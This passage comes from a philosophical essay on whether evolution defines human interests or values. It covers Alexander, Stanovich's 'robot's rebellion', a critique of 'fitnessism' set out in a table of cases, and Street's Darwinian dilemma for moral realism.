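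He is right about the order of explanation in biology, but a person's reasons can follow a different order. A woman who carries an umbrella only to stay dry will leave it at home if she learns that it won't rain. Similarly, someone who wanted happiness only as a means to reproduction would stop caring about it once it could do nothing for her descendants. Yet a woman of eighty with no living relatives still prefers a happy year to a miserable one.

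Alexander does not think that people reason in this way. He writes that most people would give the wrong answer if asked what their interests are, and that animals pursue theirs without knowing what they are. By "interests" he means what lifetimes have evolved to accomplish. This is a legitimate use of the word, but it makes his claim one about function, so we can't infer from it what people want for its own sake.

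The difference matters most for his main evidence, ageing. The biologist George Williams proposed in 1957 that a gene can spread if it helps its carriers early in life, even if it harms them later. Suppose that carriers of a gene have 2.1 children on average instead of 2, but develop heart disease at seventy. The gene can spread because its carriers have their children before they fall ill. Alexander regards ageing as proof that human interests are reproductive. Ageing is good evidence that selection does not favour the longest possible life. But it would be odd to say that a seventy-year-old man's heart disease serves his interests, or that he acts against them by treating it.

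Alexander also disputes apparent examples of selflessness. In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer (1981) pointed out that British blood donors receive no payment, get no priority if they need blood, and never meet the patients they help. When the social researcher Richard Titmuss asked thousands of donors for their reasons, fewer than 2% gave self-interested ones. Alexander replies that people admire blood donors and treat them better, and he asks how many donors keep their donations secret.

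A survey could answer that question. But he also repeats a suggestion that self-deception may help even secret donors to seem selfless, and admits that this makes his view look almost untestable. Even if researchers found such a benefit, it would explain only why people evolved to enjoy helping, without showing that a woman who gives blood and tells nobody is really seeking a better reputation.

### Rejecting the interests of genes

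Richard Dawkins, who popularised the gene's-eye view of evolution, never thought that people had to serve their genes. The first edition of *The Selfish Gene* (1976) ends, "We, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators." In a note to a later edition, he added that people rebel in a small way whenever they use contraception. Similarly, Alexander quoted with approval the science writer Albert Rosenfeld, who thought that understanding genetic control would let people "work for ourselves, instead of for our genes".

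The psychologist Keith Stanovich built a theory on this idea in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). He distinguishes what gets a person's genes copied from what helps the person achieve their own goals. Escaping from a tiger does both. Sex with contraception can help a couple achieve their goals without copying their genes. A hot-tempered fight over status can help copy a man's genes without helping him achieve his goals, if such fights once won enough mates to make up for the deaths they caused.

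Stanovich thinks people's fast, automatic responses are tied more closely to what helped their genes spread in the past, and that slower reasoning gives them more freedom to pursue their own goals. He compares this with controlling a vehicle on Mars. Signals take minutes to arrive, so engineers cannot steer it around every rock and must build it to make decisions for itself. An organism that can make its own decisions may use that ability for purposes that do nothing for its genes.

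His distinction between genes and persons is more convincing than the one between fast and slow thinking. A father's love for his daughter is automatic, but it is also one of the things he values most on reflection. A man who carefully plans to have a hundred children through private sperm donation uses slow reasoning to spread his genes.

Steven Pinker applied the distinction to himself in *How the Mind Works* (1997). He wrote that he was voluntarily childless and had spent his time on research, writing, friends, students and jogging. He added that "if my genes don't like it, they can go jump in the lake", a joke that relies on genes being unable to like or dislike anything.

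This is also why "rebellion" is a slightly misleading word. It suggests resisting a desire, as a smoker who is trying to give up resists a craving. If men had a strong desire for descendants as such, those who ignored sperm banks would feel a similar struggle, but most men feel no urge to donate.

### The rebel's values evolved too

Critics of this view can object that selection also shaped the supposed rebels' values. Pinker's curiosity, friendships and concern for his health presumably have an evolutionary history. If so, he seems only to have exchanged one evolved motive for another.

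The Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley argued that ethical conduct requires people to combat the evolutionary process. But in a footnote that Alexander quotes, he accepted that ethics is also part of that process. He compared ethics to the governor of a steam engine, which is the part of the engine that stops it from running too fast. Similarly, an evolved love of learning can lead a man to have fewer children than he otherwise would.

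The objection would help the fitness model only if people set these values aside whenever they conflicted with fitness. Suppose curiosity evolved because people who explored found more food. A woman who devotes her life to astronomy and has no children is not looking for food, and she may never have wanted descendants. Her curiosity counts against the fitness model even though selection produced it.

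Singer thinks that reasoning can take people further from the concerns they evolved with. Someone who has to justify an action to a group can't just say "It's good for me", because everyone else could say the same. They have to give reasons that treat everyone's interests alike. Once people accept that their own interests matter no more than their neighbours', they will find it hard to explain why their neighbours' interests matter more than foreigners'.

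Alexander doubts that people reason like this in practice. He asks why anyone would have adopted a way of thinking that sets aside the people closest to them, and suggests that reason may have evolved to help people favour themselves. He could be right about the origin of reason, but people can put an ability to new uses. They probably first learned to count for practical purposes such as tracking goods, and some later proved theorems about prime numbers.

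Nobody can examine their values from a position outside all of them. Stanovich uses the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must repair their boat at sea. They can replace any rotten plank, but only while standing on the others. A man can give up his wish for revenge because he cares about fairness, and can later ask whether his idea of fairness is too narrow. His evolved values may limit which values he ends up with, but he need not care about fitness at any stage.

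### Should people pursue fitness?

Facts about selection cannot by themselves establish that people ought to pursue fitness. According to what Irons and others call Hume's law, after the philosopher David Hume, a conclusion about what ought to be the case does not follow from facts alone. To get from "selection favoured people who had many descendants" to "people ought to have many descendants", we need another premise, such as "people ought to do what selection favoured".

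That premise makes moral questions depend on the wrong facts. The biologist E. O. Wilson argued that homosexuality may have spread because it benefited relatives, so nobody could justify suppressing it as unnatural. Alexander asks whether suppression would be justified if homosexuality had not evolved in this way. Most people who oppose suppression would say no, so their reason can't be how homosexuality evolved.

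Alexander himself writes that having evolved to serve our genes "in no way suggests that we are obliged to serve them". He does argue from facts to one recommendation, that people ought to study evolution if they want to be masters of their own fates and conscious effort is the best way to achieve this. But the recommendation depends on people having that desire, and it does not imply that anyone should have children.

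Some philosophers think biology can support morality more directly. *Function, Fitness, Flourishing* bases the norms of human life on the difference between proper functioning and malfunction, and uses evolutionary ideas to explain what human flourishing is. The dissertation *Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory* argues that Aristotle, Kant and Mill all tried to bridge the gap between facts and values by identifying something that every human values for its own sake. It proposes to do the same from an evolutionary perspective.

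Both approaches are controversial, and even if one of them is correct, fitness need not be the moral standard. If morality starts from what people value for its own sake, it will start from things like companionship, health and their own children. If it starts from proper functioning, a man who loves his wife and has had a vasectomy is a difficult case, because his desire for her works normally and only a deliberate operation stops it from leading to children. To call his life defective, we would have to explain why that function matters more than his reasons for the operation.

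A few people accept fitness as a moral standard, a view one defender calls "fitnessism". The table uses the simplest version, that each person should maximise his or her own inclusive fitness, other things being equal.

| Case | Effect on the judge's own inclusive fitness | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A man could have five children through a clinic | 5 × 1/2 = +2.5 | He should donate |
| His brother could have five children this way | 5 × 1/4 = +1.25 | He should encourage his brother |
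| An unrelated man could have five children this way | None directly, but the judge's share of the next generation falls | He should discourage the other man |
| A woman has no children instead of two, and her help lets her sister have two more | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | She acts wrongly |
| An infertile woman helps her sister to have one more child | +0.25 | She acts rightly |
| A childless woman without relatives could have one child, but the pregnancy has a 50% chance of killing both of them | 0.5 × 1/2 = +0.25 | She should become pregnant |
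| A fertility doctor secretly uses his own sperm to conceive twenty children | 20 × 1/2 = +10 | He acts rightly if he escapes punishment |

Few people would accept the last two judgements. The third row raises another problem, because two men who both accept the standard will each think that he should donate and the other should not. They can agree on what the standard requires of each of them, but it gives them no shared view of whether more men should donate.

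The defender of fitnessism replies that the view concerns the survival of genes over the very long term, not having as many children as possible. He says that violence is wrong partly because all humans are related, and that a childless person can do well by helping others. But Hamilton's measure of relatedness is about zero between strangers, no matter how many genes all humans share. If the defender counts every shared gene instead, a stranger's child is almost as valuable as one's own. People would then have little reason to donate sperm and no special reason to avoid childlessness. That standard would be much easier to accept, but it would have little to do with fitness.

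### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Evolution may still matter to ethics because it influences what people believe is right. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street argues that selection has had an enormous influence on people's judgements about value. For example, most people think they have stronger duties to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return a favour. People inclined to think this way probably left more descendants than others.

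Street argues against realism, the view that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. In a 2008 paper that Muus quotes, she describes a "striking coincidence" between the judgements people believe to be true and those that selection pushed them towards. She thinks realists have two ways to respond, both bad.

People who believe that value doesn't depend on what anyone cares about can say that selection had nothing to do with the truth about value, but then it would be remarkable luck if selection had led people to that truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide where the boat goes. Or they can say that selection favoured people who recognised moral truths, but Street thinks there is a simpler explanation. A mother who feels that her baby's hunger is a reason to feed it will feed it, and the baby is more likely to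 survive. This explains why the feeling spread without supposing that it also detected a truth. Street concludes that value depends on what people care about.

Realists can reply that selection does not explain every moral judgement equally well. It is hard to see how it would have favoured the belief that a stranger's welfare matters as much as one's own. Singer, who defends such impartial concern, wrote in a preface to the 2011 edition of his book that he had become more open to the idea of objective truth in ethics. Street can answer that people reach impartial beliefs by reasoning from other values, which selection also shaped, so their conclusions still reflect its influence.

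Neither side needs to suppose that anyone has fitness as a goal. Street's explanation requires only that certain judgements led to more descendants, and these judgements are about babies, friends and favours. A mother's judgement that she should feed her baby doesn't depend on the baby carrying her genes, since an adoptive mother can feel just as strongly that her baby's hunger is a reason to get up in the night.
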